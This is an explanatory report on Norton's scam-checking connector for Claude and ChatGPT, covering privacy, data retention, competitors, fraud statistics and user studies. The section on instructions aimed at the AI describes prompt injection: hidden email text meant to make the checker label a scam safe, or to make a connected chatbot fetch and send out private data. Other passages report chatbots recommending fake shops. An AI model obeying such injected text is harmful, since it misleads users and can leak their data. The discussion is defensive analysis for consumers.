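A verdict covers only the material the checker receives. A scam that depends on a reply often starts with a message that contains no evidence of fraud, and a "safe" verdict on that message can do harm later. Suppose someone checks a friendly text from a stranger, gets "safe", and starts chatting. When the stranger mentions an investment three weeks later, the user may remember the verdict as a judgment of the stranger, although it covered only the first text.

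If scammers and honest strangers are equally likely to send a particular greeting, the check can't use it to tell them apart. The remedy is to run the check again on the whole conversation when something changes, especially when the other person asks for money or wants to move to another app.

A similar problem arises when the user crops evidence out of a screenshot. The held-package text, for instance, looks far more innocent without the sender's number and the link. The number alone can matter a lot, as the Philippine country code did for the Croatian speeding fine. A screenshot of an email may also leave out the sender's address, because many mail apps show only the sender's name until the reader taps on it, and a scammer can choose any name.

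Some users crop what they submit because Norton suggests removing irrelevant personal details. They can safely cover their own name and address, but the sender's details should stay in because they are evidence.

Phone calls are even harder to check. *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams* (Stark, 2026) mentions call-back scams, in which the scammer gets the victim to make the call. The message may contain little more than a phone number and a reason to call it. Genie can check the number, but scammers can change numbers easily, and a new one has no history. Once the call begins, there is no text to submit. The victim could type a summary, but it would include only what they noticed, and a skilled scammer will try to keep them too busy to write one. It works better to hang up and call the bank on the number printed on the card.

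### Instructions aimed at the AI

A language model reads both its instructions and the material it has to judge as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in an email, web page or image so that an AI system will follow it as an instruction. A scammer would use it to try to make the checker label a scam message safe.

With the Norton tool, such text could reach two systems. Claude or ChatGPT reads whatever the user pastes in, and Genie reads whatever the chatbot passes on, possibly along with the page behind a link. Genie's exposure depends on its underlying model, which Norton hasn't identified. A general language model might follow an injected command, while a simple classifier wouldn't, though the extra words can still change its score.

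How the user submits the message also matters. A sender can hide text in an email so that a human reader doesn't see it. A screenshot leaves that text out, but copying the whole email may include it. The hidden text usually becomes visible when the user pastes the email into a chat, where it is a strong sign of fraud. A real bank has no reason to include a note to an AI system in a letter to a customer, so a well-designed checker should treat any such note as evidence against the sender.

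It is unclear how well Genie resists injected instructions. A tester could find out by submitting the same scams with and without the instructions and counting how many verdicts change, separately for Genie's card and for the chatbot's comments. The two counts could easily differ, because an instruction that has no effect on Genie might still lead Claude to play down a warning on the card. This is another reason to read the card itself. Link data also offers some protection, because the text of an email can't change a domain's registration date.

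People who have connected Norton to Claude may also have connected their email or files. A scammer could inject an instruction for the chatbot to retrieve private information or send it somewhere, which may do more harm than a wrong verdict. OpenAI's rule against automatically opening addresses its crawler hasn't recorded blocks one way of getting such data out. Users can also set their other connectors to "Ask", so the chatbot needs approval before using them.

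### Fake shops that chatbots recommend

In late October 2026, Norton began warning about scams that start in the chatbot's own answers. "Nobody has to trick the chatbot, it recommends the site on its own," Jakub Kroustek, who directs threat research at Gen Threat Labs, told Stark. Kroustek said this happens because chatbots "aren't built to spot scams".

Norton's evidence is weak. Norton (2026) reports a 54% increase over 90 days in malicious content that reached Gen users through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It gives no starting number, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 154 or from 100,000 to 154,000. It also doesn't say how much chatbot use grew, and if Gen's users followed 54% more chatbot links over the same 90 days, the average link was as safe as before. Norton also published the figure while announcing a product that guards against this danger.

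Norton gave Stark one example of a fake shop in a chatbot's answer. Stark couldn't reproduce it with the same question, but repeated attempts turned up at least one shop that looked fake. A version of the question for Stark's own location produced a made-up result. In an undated article, Techlicious was not persuaded that bad chatbot links were a major phishing risk yet, and asked Norton and others for more data.

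Among the tests by other researchers, Podqi's test of shopping questions is the most detailed. Antipov (2026) explains the method in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September. Risky sites appeared in about 9% of them, and about one answer in twenty recommended such a site to the shopper. For questions about regional shops and international delivery, risky sites appeared in 16% of answers. In one such answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

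Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so it benefits from alarming results. It defined "risky" broadly enough to include abandoned domains, which a scammer might later take over. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. Podqi also wrote the questions, so the test can't show how many real shoppers clicked on a risky link or lost money. Even so, one in twenty is too many when people may treat the answers as advice.

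TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found ChatGPT linking to copies of the websites of two British shops, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. OpenAI removed the copies from ChatGPT's search index. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which six of nine models recommended an invented company in at least 94% of runs, while Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out.

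The source of bad links in chatbot answers seems to have changed. In mid-2025, the main worry was that models made addresses up. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a model was asked for the login pages of various brands and suggested 131 addresses. More than 34% of them had nothing to do with the brand, and some of those domains were unregistered, so a scammer could have bought one and waited for visitors. Now that chatbots search the web, more of the bad links come from live pages, according to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*. Scammers write pages to rank well in AI answers, much as they used to write them for search engines.

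When a chatbot with web access checks a suspicious shop or email address, it may find pages that the scammer wrote. Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer organization, published an account by a writer who tried to verify an email address using Google. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, identified the address as legitimate, but it belonged to a scammer.

Norton's separate record of websites helps here because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot finds. Someone who gets a shop recommendation from Claude can ask Norton to check the link before buying anything. But as with the fake download page, the shopper has to think of asking, and few people would expect to need to check a link from an assistant they already rely on for advice.

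### Norton Safe AI

To address this problem, Gen added Safe AI to Norton 360 on 28 October 2026. Safe AI works without the user asking a question. It followed AI Agent Protection, a beta for AI tools that act on a user's behalf, which Gen (2026) announced in April.

Safe AI has three parts. Safe Links marks potentially harmful links in ChatGPT and Claude answers before the user opens them. Action Shield is meant to stop unwanted actions by an AI tool, including those caused by prompt injection. Safe Zone lets the user decide which files AI tools may read or change.

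Safe Links is the part most relevant to fake shops. It fixes the main weakness of the Genie connector because it doesn't require the user to become suspicious first. How many fake shops it catches will depend on Norton's link data, which, like all such databases, has gaps for new sites. Norton gives no test results for any of the three parts.

Action Shield can block harmful actions, which is narrower protection than its description might suggest. If injected text merely persuades Claude to call a scam email safe, there is no action to block. Safe AI might not have stopped the attack through claude.ai, because the victims arrived through a Google ad rather than a link in a chatbot's answer, and they ran the command themselves. Norton 360's ordinary malware protection would have had a better chance of stopping it.

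The product also works in fewer places than the connector. Safe AI runs only on Windows and Mac computers, and Safe Zone only on Windows. Safe Links works with ChatGPT and Claude in a browser but not in their desktop apps. Action Shield supports Claude and three programs used mainly by developers and AI enthusiasts (Cursor, OpenClaw and VS Code), but not ChatGPT. The product has no phone version, so someone who gets the held-package text and asks Claude about it on the same phone has only the connector.

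## Who receives the messages, and what does Norton gain?

When someone uses Claude to check the text message about a held package, Anthropic receives the message, and Norton receives a copy once the tool runs. Anthropic also has the rest of the conversation. Norton says it receives only what the user shares when calling on the tool, so it shouldn't see earlier questions, such as one about the user's debts. Each company stores its copy under its own rules, and deleting the chat doesn't delete Norton's copy.

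### The chatbot company's copy

For people who use Claude personally, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* covers the conversation but not the copy Norton receives. Anthropic encrypts the data it transfers, but connected services process it on their own computers and under their own terms, possibly outside the United States. Business customers can require Claude to run only in the United States, but that setting doesn't affect where Norton processes data.

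ChatGPT may send an app more than the pasted message. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app may receive relevant parts of the conversation and, if the user has Memory on, relevant details saved from earlier chats. It may also receive the user's IP address, browser or device details, time zone and approximate location. Not every app gets all of this, and OpenAI doesn't specify what Norton gets. Norton's assurance about chat history comes from its FAQ for Claude, so ChatGPT users can't assume it covers them. A saved memory could improve a check. For example, a request for a customs fee is suspicious if the user never shops abroad. But the memory would also give Norton information the user hadn't meant to share.

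When OpenAI opened its app store, Tech Brew's *ChatGPT is one step closer to knowing everything about you* (2026) warned that the store would give ChatGPT and the connected apps more of people's data. Norton's app is less of a concern because it works without access to an inbox, calendar or shopping account.

OpenAI may also use the conversation to train its models. On personal plans, this depends on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", although some apps have restrictions that keep their data out of training. OpenAI doesn't train on Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces by default. But in some Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorized administrators can see records of the requests sent to an app and the responses, so an employer may be able to read a message that an employee checks on a work account.

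Disconnecting Norton stops future checks but doesn't delete old ones. OpenAI says existing chats and saved memories remain after a user disconnects an app, so the user has to delete them separately.

### What Norton keeps

Norton's *Products Privacy Notice* has a section on Genie with a storage period for each kind of data.

| Data | How long Norton keeps it |
|---|---|
| Original texts, emails, screenshots and images, including any personal information in them | 30 days |
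| The user's questions and conversations with Genie | 30 days |
| Text of submissions with personal data removed | 1 year |
| Phone numbers, email addresses and similar details of senders it can't classify | 1 year after the last sighting |
| The same details for suspected scammers, and for senders flagged by mistake | Up to 5 years after the last sighting |
| Phone numbers that are publicly available and that Norton has classified | Forever |

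Norton would therefore delete the original held-package text after a month and a version without personal details after a year. If Norton suspects a scam, it can keep the sender's number for five years, and the five years start again whenever somebody else reports the same number. This is sensible for a scammer's number, because Norton can use the number only while it is stored.

The section on Genie describes an app and doesn't mention Claude or ChatGPT. The FAQ for Claude refers users to Norton's privacy policy for details, so the same periods probably apply, but Norton should say so. Some entries can't apply in quite the same way. For example, the notice includes the email address from which a user sends a submission, but a request from Claude reaches Norton from Anthropic's network without a Norton account attached.

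Because users have no account, Norton has less information to connect a message with the person who checked it. But if that person later asks Norton to delete the message, Norton may have no easy way to find it. Most users would probably have to wait for the 30 days to pass.

Norton uses submissions to detect scams, to improve its detection and the quality of future conversations, and for general cybersecurity research. The notice's Genie section doesn't list advertising as a purpose, but Gen's general privacy notice for all its brands also applies, and Gen tells customers to read both.

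### Other people's details

A suspicious message usually contains information about other people as well as the user, and those people haven't agreed to send anything to Norton. An email may include the names of all its recipients, and a screenshot of a family group chat may show several people's phone numbers and photos.

Keeping a sender's phone number is harder to justify when the sender is honest than when the sender is a scammer. Suppose a daughter texts her father from a new phone, and he checks the text with Genie because scammers often pretend to be a relative with a new number. Norton can keep her number for a year if Genie answers "unknown", or for five years if Genie wrongly flags the text and Norton later corrects the mistake. A record of such corrections helps Norton avoid repeating mistakes, but the daughter won't know that the company has her number.

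Users give up the most privacy when they check for scams that develop over a conversation, such as romance scams. A good check needs the whole exchange, which may contain photos, confessions and details of the user's savings. The package text, by comparison, contains almost nothing private. A user worried about a new online friend can first ask the chatbot with Norton switched off, so that only one company sees the conversation.

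### Ask, always allow or block

Claude has three permission settings for each tool in a connector. According to Rentman, which offers a Claude connector for its equipment-rental software, Claude can use the tool automatically, must ask for approval each time, or can't use it at all. Norton recommends the first, "Always allow".

Choosing "Always allow" makes checks faster, and it is less risky for Norton's tool than for most connectors. With an email connector, that setting could let Claude send a message the user never approved. Norton's scam check only returns an assessment, so the main risk is to privacy, because Claude may send messages to Norton without being asked. For example, someone who pastes in an angry email from a landlord and asks "Is this legit?" may want advice on tenancy law, but Claude could send the email to Norton instead.

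"Ask" gives the user a chance to stop that. But it adds a tap to every check, and people who see the same prompt often enough tend to approve it without reading. The extra tap hardly matters for somebody who checks a message every week or two. An older relative who finds such prompts confusing may be better off with "Always allow", because a check abandoned halfway gives them no protection.

Blocking makes most sense for the product support tool, which a scam check doesn't need.

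According to Anthropic, users can also switch connectors on and off for a single conversation from the "+" menu in the chat. The best compromise may be to leave the scam check on "Always allow" and turn Norton off in any conversation it shouldn't see. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organization's owner can set stricter permissions that members can't override.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings organized by risk: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and, for some apps, "Allow all actions". A scam check changes nothing in any account, so it looks like a low-risk action. But OpenAI also says that sharing sensitive personal or financial information may need extra review, and a message about a bank account could contain such information. A user might therefore see an approval prompt for one scam check but not for another.

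### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

Anthropic labels the connectors in Claude by how closely it has reviewed them.

| Label | Anthropic's review |
|---|---|
| Verified | Tests each tool for quality and compatibility, and checks the connector against the directory's policy |
| Community | Screens the connector before listing it, but doesn't review it in depth |
| Custom | None; the user added the connector by its address |

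When a developer submits a connector, Anthropic scans it automatically and lists it as Community by default. Anthropic may then select connectors that look especially useful for a closer review. Developers can't apply for the Verified label. Reviewers also look for patterns associated with prompt injection, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation*.

Neither Norton's FAQ nor its launch article mentions which label the Norton connector has. Users can check in the directory, where verified connectors have a checkmark and community connectors have a "Community" label. Claude also shows a reminder before a user connects a community connector.

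Even a verification checkmark would show little about the tool's privacy or accuracy. Anthropic writes that verification "isn't a security audit". A functional test can show that Norton's scam check returns an answer, but not how often the answer is right. It also can't show whether Norton deletes a screenshot after 30 days, because any deletion would happen on Norton's servers.

The labels are more useful for spotting an imposter. Anyone can add a custom connector by entering a name and an address, so a scammer could publish instructions for adding "Norton" that give the address of the scammer's own server. The scammer would then receive everything the victim checked and could reply that it was safe. There are no reports of this happening with Norton, but criminals have already used fake instructions on Anthropic's website to spread malware, so adding Norton only from the directory is a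 sensible precaution.

OpenAI's help pages on app data and permissions don't describe similar labels, but they do state that an app's provider handles information under its own terms. oracore.dev's *OpenAI service terms put app risk on users*, a secondhand account of the terms, concludes that OpenAI leaves responsibility for an app's behavior with the user and the developer. So on either platform, privacy depends mostly on whether Norton keeps its promises.

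### The Avast case

Norton's parent company also owns Avast, a security brand that broke its promises about privacy. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against Avast for selling records of the websites its customers had visited. Avast had advertised its antivirus software and browser extensions as protection against online tracking, but the FTC alleged that it used them to collect the records, stored the records indefinitely, and sold them without adequate notice or consent.

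Avast sold browsing data to more than 100 buyers through a subsidiary called Jumpshot. The data was detailed, and the FTC said it could be linked back to individuals. Yet Avast's privacy policy had described it as "anonymous and aggregate", according to *Avast ordered to stop selling browsing data from its browsing privacy apps*.

Avast collected and sold the data between 2014 and 2020. An investigation by PCMag and a reporter who now writes for 404 Media revealed the sales in 2020, and Jumpshot has since closed. Norton's owner merged with Avast in 2022, and AV-Comparatives' *Norton* dates Gen's ownership of the Norton brand to November of that year. So Avast stopped collecting and selling the data about two years or more before it and Norton became part of the same company.

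The legal case came after the merger. The FTC announced a proposed settlement on 22 February 2024, according to the law firm Hunton. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order banning Avast from selling, licensing web browsing data* (2024) dates the final order to 27 June. The order requires Avast to:

- pay $16.5 million, which the FTC expects to use to compensate consumers;
- stop selling or licensing browsing data from Avast products for advertising;
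- get express consent before selling or licensing browsing data from other products for advertising;
- delete the data that went to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms derived from it;
- notify the customers whose data it sold without consent;
- set up a comprehensive privacy program.

The order offers little direct protection to Genie users. The FTC describes it as applying to Avast and its subsidiaries, and Norton is a sister brand, not a subsidiary. The order also concerns browsing data, whereas Genie receives messages.

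The case is a reason to be careful with the statement in Norton's notice that it keeps the text of submissions for a year "with personal data removed", because Avast's customers had a similar assurance about their browsing records. Nothing suggests that Norton sells scam submissions. Removing names and numbers works well for a mass-mailed text about a parcel, but less well for a long personal conversation, in which a job, a town and an illness may be enough to identify someone. Outsiders can't check how thoroughly Norton removes such details.

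### What Norton gets from a free check

Norton offers the check for free, and its most obvious benefit is advertising. People see Norton's name when they are worried about a scam, which is when they are most likely to want protection. The connector can also recommend Norton's products to users who ask.

There is nothing wrong with this, but it would be a problem if Norton's commercial interest influenced the verdicts. A security company sells more when people feel threatened, and Norton hasn't published the threshold at which Genie issues a warning. The little evidence available is reassuring. In Pogorelec's review, Genie judged a discount email from a password manager to be safe, although Norton makes its own password manager. But that is one email, and a proper test would compare how often Genie wrongly flags emails from Norton's competitors with how often it wrongly flags emails from other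 companies.

The submissions may be worth more to Norton than any sales. Lists of dangerous links miss most new scam sites, but people who check messages send Norton new scams on the day they arrive, often with the link and the sender's number. Norton can use these to improve Genie, which is also part of the subscriptions it sells. Users gain too, since a person who checks the package text today may get a better answer because someone else checked it yesterday.

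Norton also gets a place in the software where people now ask for advice. Gen (2026) describes the launch as an expansion into "leading AI ecosystems", and Salivio reports it as part of a wider push to put Norton's scam detection inside mainstream AI assistants. If people ask Claude about a suspicious text instead of opening a security app, Norton wants to keep reaching them through Claude's answer.

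Norton also sells protection against those assistants. When it launched Safe AI in October 2026, its general manager, Dagim Girma, said most AI tools "should really come with a warning label that safety isn't included". LiveNews.co.nz's *Norton Launches Safe AI to Help You Use AI* (2026), a copy of the press release, cites Gen research in which more than two-thirds of people worried about privacy, data breaches or losing control when using an AI assistant that acts for them. The free connector encourages people to bring their problems to a chatbot, and the paid product addresses the risks of doing so. Both may be useful, but Norton isn't a neutral source on how dangerous chatbots are.

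Gen doesn't seem to have published how many people use the connector or how many of them later buy a subscription. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether chatbots are a serious sales channel for Gen or mainly a way to keep its brand visible.

### Malwarebytes, McAfee and the rest

Norton's main competitors offer much the same arrangement. The table compares the three companies' connectors for Claude.

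| | Norton | Malwarebytes | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to Claude | 30 June 2026 | 25 April 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| What it checks | Messages, emails, links, domains, phone numbers and images | Links, phone numbers, email addresses and domain registrations | Emails, texts, social media messages, links and screenshots |
| Needs an account or subscription? | No account | No account or subscription | No subscription |
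| Verdicts | Safe; malicious or suspicious; unknown | Safe; suspicious; malicious; unknown | An explanation of the risk, with no published set of labels |
| What the company receives | The content the user shares for the check | Only the links, phone numbers and email addresses | The texts, emails and links the user submits |

The competitors' dates come from PromptArmor's *Malwarebytes Connector Risk* and *McAfee Connector Risk*. Malwarebytes announced its connector on 30 April, a few days after the listed date, according to TechIntelPro's *Malwarebytes Launches Free Scam Detection Connector for Claude* (2026). Malwarebytes therefore reached Claude about two months before Norton.

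The most important difference is that Claude sends Malwarebytes only the links, phone numbers and email addresses from the chat. Malwarebytes says it doesn't store the user's messages or personal information. For the package text, it would receive the short link but not the sentence about a $2.99 fee. This is better for privacy, but it leaves Claude to judge the wording. If a romance scam contains none of these details, Malwarebytes has nothing to check.

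Unlike Norton, Malwarebytes distinguishes between "malicious" items, which are confirmed threats, and "suspicious" items, which may be dangerous but haven't been confirmed. It also warns that the lack of information about an "unknown" item doesn't make it safe.

Malwarebytes' connector includes a tool for reporting scams to the company's researchers, which Norton's doesn't have. A report contains only the link, number or address. Users might want to keep this tool on "Ask" even if they allow the others to run automatically, because a mistaken report could cause trouble for an honest business.

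McAfee works more like Norton, analyzing a message's wording as well as checking its links. The company says its connector is designed for all languages. It tells users to type "@McAfee" in their question, which makes Claude less likely to send a message to McAfee by accident.

Norton's competitors McAfee and Malwarebytes both use their free checks to promote paid products, so Norton's sales interest is normal for this kind of tool. McAfee advertises its McAfee+ Advanced plan in the instructions for its connector. In its announcement, republished by CIO Influence, Malwarebytes recommends its paid services for "deeper insights" and human support.

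Tom's Guide listed five scam-checking plugins for ChatGPT in October 2026: Norton, Malwarebytes, McAfee, IsThisSpam and Jacana Scam Check. The last two are much less well known, so users may want to check who runs them and how long they keep messages before pasting in anything private.

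## Who asks chatbots about scams, and does asking protect them?

ChatGPT users were sending about 15 million messages a month about possible scams in September 2025, before Norton offered its tool there. That count doesn't show whether anyone kept their money, and victims of the costliest scams often don't suspect a scam, so they have no reason to ask.

### What people lose, and to which scams

In the US, the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, puts reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, from 3 million reports. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives $20.9 billion, from about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Adding the totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from that center. The FBI's total also includes crimes against companies, such as $3 billion lost to emails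 that trick businesses into sending payments to a criminal's account.

The table gives the FBI's figures for six types of scam. The averages are total losses divided by the number of complaints, including complaints from people who lost nothing.

| Type | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
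| Tech or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Employment | 24,688 | $363 million | $14,700 |
| Romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |

Phishing was the most common complaint but accounted for only 1% of losses. Investment fraud made up 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. The true gap is probably smaller, because a phishing message that leads to a bigger fraud may be counted as that fraud. Even so, most of the money goes to scams unlike the held-package text. According to the FBI, cryptocurrency investment scams typically begin with a text, an ad, or contact on social media or a dating app. The scammer moves the victim to a messaging platform, shows them fake profits, and encourages them to invest more. Like other reply-based scams, these are hard to detect from the opening message.

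The same gap between attempts and losses affects security companies' statistics. Gen says that scams make up more than 90 percent of the threats it blocks. That figure counts a thousand blocked copies of a fake package delivery text as a thousand threats, and it leaves out losses from scams that Gen didn't block, such as a phone call that empties a retirement account.

People aged 60 and over reported the largest losses to the FBI, totaling $7.7 billion, or about $38,500 per complaint, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. According to HousingWire, they lost $3.52 billion to investment fraud, $1.04 billion to tech and customer support scams, and $584 million to romance scams. They bore about half of all reported tech support losses and more than 60% of romance losses.

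The FTC's figure for the same age group is much lower, at just over $3 billion. One likely reason is that only 46% of the FTC's fraud reports gave an age (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*), compared with about 84% of the FBI's fraud complaints.

A small number of victims account for most of this money. Losses of more than $100,000 made up 6% of older people's loss reports and 70% of the dollars, according to the FTC report quoted in Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (2026). In 2025, 6,769 people reported losses that large (Inland News Today, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*, 2026). A tool that prevented tens of thousands of small losses would help many people but barely reduce the total.

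These figures cover only reported losses. The FTC estimates that people over 60 actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. It estimated that people of all ages lost up to $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's figures to estimate losses in 2025.

The ranges are wide because nobody knows how many victims don't report their losses. In one study the FTC cites, only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that held for every victim, each dollar reported would represent about $21 lost. But someone who loses their savings is probably more likely to report it than someone who loses $30. Since a few huge losses dominate the total, the estimate depends heavily on how much more likely people with large losses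 are to report them.

### Fifteen million messages a month

The ChatGPT figure comes from OpenAI's September 2025 newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, which attributes it to the company's scam investigator Jack Stubbs. It is a count of messages, not people or scams. If a typical check takes three messages, such as the suspicious text, a follow-up question and a thank-you, 15 million messages would be five million checks.

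Stubbs also estimated that for every scammer's attempt to misuse ChatGPT, three people use it to protect themselves. Within about a week, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) gave a more cautious estimate, that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. OpenAI hasn't published its method for either estimate.

The ratio can't show whether ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes. A check usually protects one person, but one operation OpenAI describes used ChatGPT to write texts that it sent in bulk to American phone numbers. Suppose a scammer uses ChatGPT once to write a message, sends it to 10,000 people, and three of them ask ChatGPT about it. The ratio is then three to one in favor of protection, even though the other 9,997 recipients didn't ask.

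OpenAI has probably also missed some of the scammers. It says most of their requests are for simple tasks such as translation, and a request to translate "How was your weekend?" looks the same whoever makes it.

OpenAI says it saw ChatGPT help people correctly identify every scam operation in its October report. This is good evidence that some users get the right answer, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT is right, because OpenAI doesn't say how many others got the wrong answer.

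OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer count, and Stubbs didn't give one in a 2026 Fox News interview, *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*. There is no comparable figure for Claude.

### Older people ask less

The newsletter also reports a survey of 1,034 US adults by TrueDot on 20 and 21 September 2025. It found that 36% of adults had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older adults had. Yet 78% of older adults were concerned about scams, compared with 68% of all adults.

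OpenAI doesn't give the number of older respondents or say what age counts as "older". If there were about 200 of them, the margin of error on the 16% would be around five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 36% includes the older respondents, so the figure for younger adults is higher, at about 41% if older respondents were a fifth of the sample.

Sixty-four percent of older adults said they would be likely to use a free, simple tool for spotting scams, close to the 67% for all adults. Norton's tool is free and fairly simple. But people often say they would use a tool and then never install it, and anyone who doesn't use a chatbot would have to start using one.

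To close this gap, OpenAI is working with AARP, a US organization for people aged 50 and over, and its technology training arm, Older Adults Technology Services. OpenAI's *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025) announced a multi-year program. It began with a video on using ChatGPT as a "second pair of eyes", which covers warning signs such as urgent language, secrecy and suspicious links. The program also includes online and in-person classes, grants to local groups, a privacy course, and training for AARP's state offices. An annual national survey will track how many older people use AI, which should show whether the 16% is rising but not whether people who take the classes lose less money.

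LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over for *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* and found that they frequently rely on people they trust to detect scams. A grandchild who uses Claude could run Norton's check for them. But someone who feels embarrassed, or whom the scammer has told to keep quiet, may find it easier to ask a chatbot. Novak describes a woman in her 70s who lost $175,000 to someone impersonating Johnny Depp and had been told by the scammers not to tell her family.

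### The people who never ask

Norton's tool can't help someone who doesn't suspect a scam and so doesn't ask about it. Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding sent chatbot-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The reporters had picked the emails that seemed most likely to work, so ordinary scams may get fewer clicks. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, couldn't explain why he had followed a link about discounts he didn't need.

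The same man had earlier given his card details in reply to an email about package delivery fees, which is very similar to the held-package scam. He kept his money because his bank blocked the $200 charge. Claude would very likely have warned him about the email if he had asked.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they need to check for a scam. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people sorted emails into phishing and legitimate and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 80 when they were right and 70 when they were wrong.

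Trust that builds over time makes asking even less likely. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI posing as human. When the partners made a request, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human. Some participants had briefly wondered whether the AI was a person. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly, so they apparently had enough evidence but needed someone else to raise the question.

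In Operation Level Up, FBI agents look for people who are currently sending money to cryptocurrency investment scammers and warn them. They notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved these victims $226 million, or about $60,000 each. That could be far too high, because there was no comparison group and any such estimate involves guessing how much more the victims would have sent, but even a much smaller saving would be impressive.

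An on-request scam check prevents a loss only if the victim asks, the checker detects the scam, and the victim heeds the warning. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of would-be victims ask, the checker detects 90% of their scams, and 80% of the people it warns heed the warning. Multiplying these rates shows that the check saves 18% of would-be victims. Perfect detection would raise this only to 20%, while persuading half of would-be victims to ask would double it to 36%.

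### Warnings that come unasked

Automatic tools skip the first of these steps. An email filter checks each message on arrival, a browser can warn people when a dangerous page opens, and some phones flag suspected scam calls. If a tool checked every scam but detected only half, and people heeded half of its warnings, it would still save 25% of the would-be victims, more than the 18% in the example above.

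The drawback of an automatic tool is that it also judges every genuine message. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would give 15 false warnings a month to someone who receives 1,500 genuine messages, and that person would probably soon ignore the warnings. Someone who asks a chatbot about five genuine messages a month would get a false alarm only once every four months on average, even at a 5% rate. A filter therefore has to let many doubtful messages through, and those are the ones most worth asking about.

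Automatic tools also check only part of a scam. An email provider can't follow a conversation that moves to WhatsApp and then to a phone call, but the user can paste both the email and the WhatsApp messages into Claude and describe the call.

Scammers can also fake warnings that people didn't ask for. According to the FTC, some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a false security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades people to move their money to "protect" it. Someone who gets such an alert can safely ask a chatbot about it because they choose the chatbot themselves. So automatic warnings and asking a chatbot work best together, and a person who can have only one should probably choose automatic warnings.

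### Does a warning change people's minds?

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI warnings during a simulated phone scam. The 98 participants heard and read 40 lines from a caller who claimed to be a prosecutor, and rated their suspicion at five stages. One group got no warning, another got a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, and the third got, at every stage, AI predictions of what the scammer would say next.

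Suspicion didn't differ significantly between the groups in the first three stages. When the caller asked for financial information, suspicion averaged 5.2 without warnings, 6.0 with the single alert and 6.3 with the predictions. At the final stage, the averages were 4.4, 5.6 and 5.7. Both kinds of warning seem to have kept people suspicious while the control group relaxed, but the published comparison doesn't show that the predictions worked better than one well-timed alert.

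Kim and colleagues told all participants in advance that the caller might be a scammer, which a real victim wouldn't know. They also measured suspicion, not whether people would hang up. A frightened person can be quite suspicious and still pay in case the threat is real.

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) also found in a user study that AI advice helped people detect scams, especially fake job postings. Participants under 25 were the worst at recognizing job scams but were less receptive to the advice. Programs for older people may therefore miss a younger group that also needs help.

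People can find a warning helpful without being better protected by it. In the *PiMRef* (2025) study, ten volunteers gave the explanations shown with emails 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness. These explanations highlighted who the sender claimed to be and what the sender wanted. All ten volunteers had a background in computer science, and with ten people in each group, the study is too small to tell us much about accuracy. Adnan and colleagues also asked people to try their conversation checker, but they describe that part of their work as exploratory rather than a controlled test.

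### When the checker wrongly says "safe"

The best evidence on bad advice comes from a Microsoft trial. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to judge. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group worked without AI. (The third group saw the emails in the order the AI had chosen, but didn't know it.)

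The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono invented some. Each analyst's set included one phishing email that the AI had supposedly labelled harmless, with a plausible reason, and one genuine email that it had supposedly labelled malicious. The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the AI, both when they could see its answer and when they couldn't.

| The AI's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
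|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correctly | 86% | 65% |
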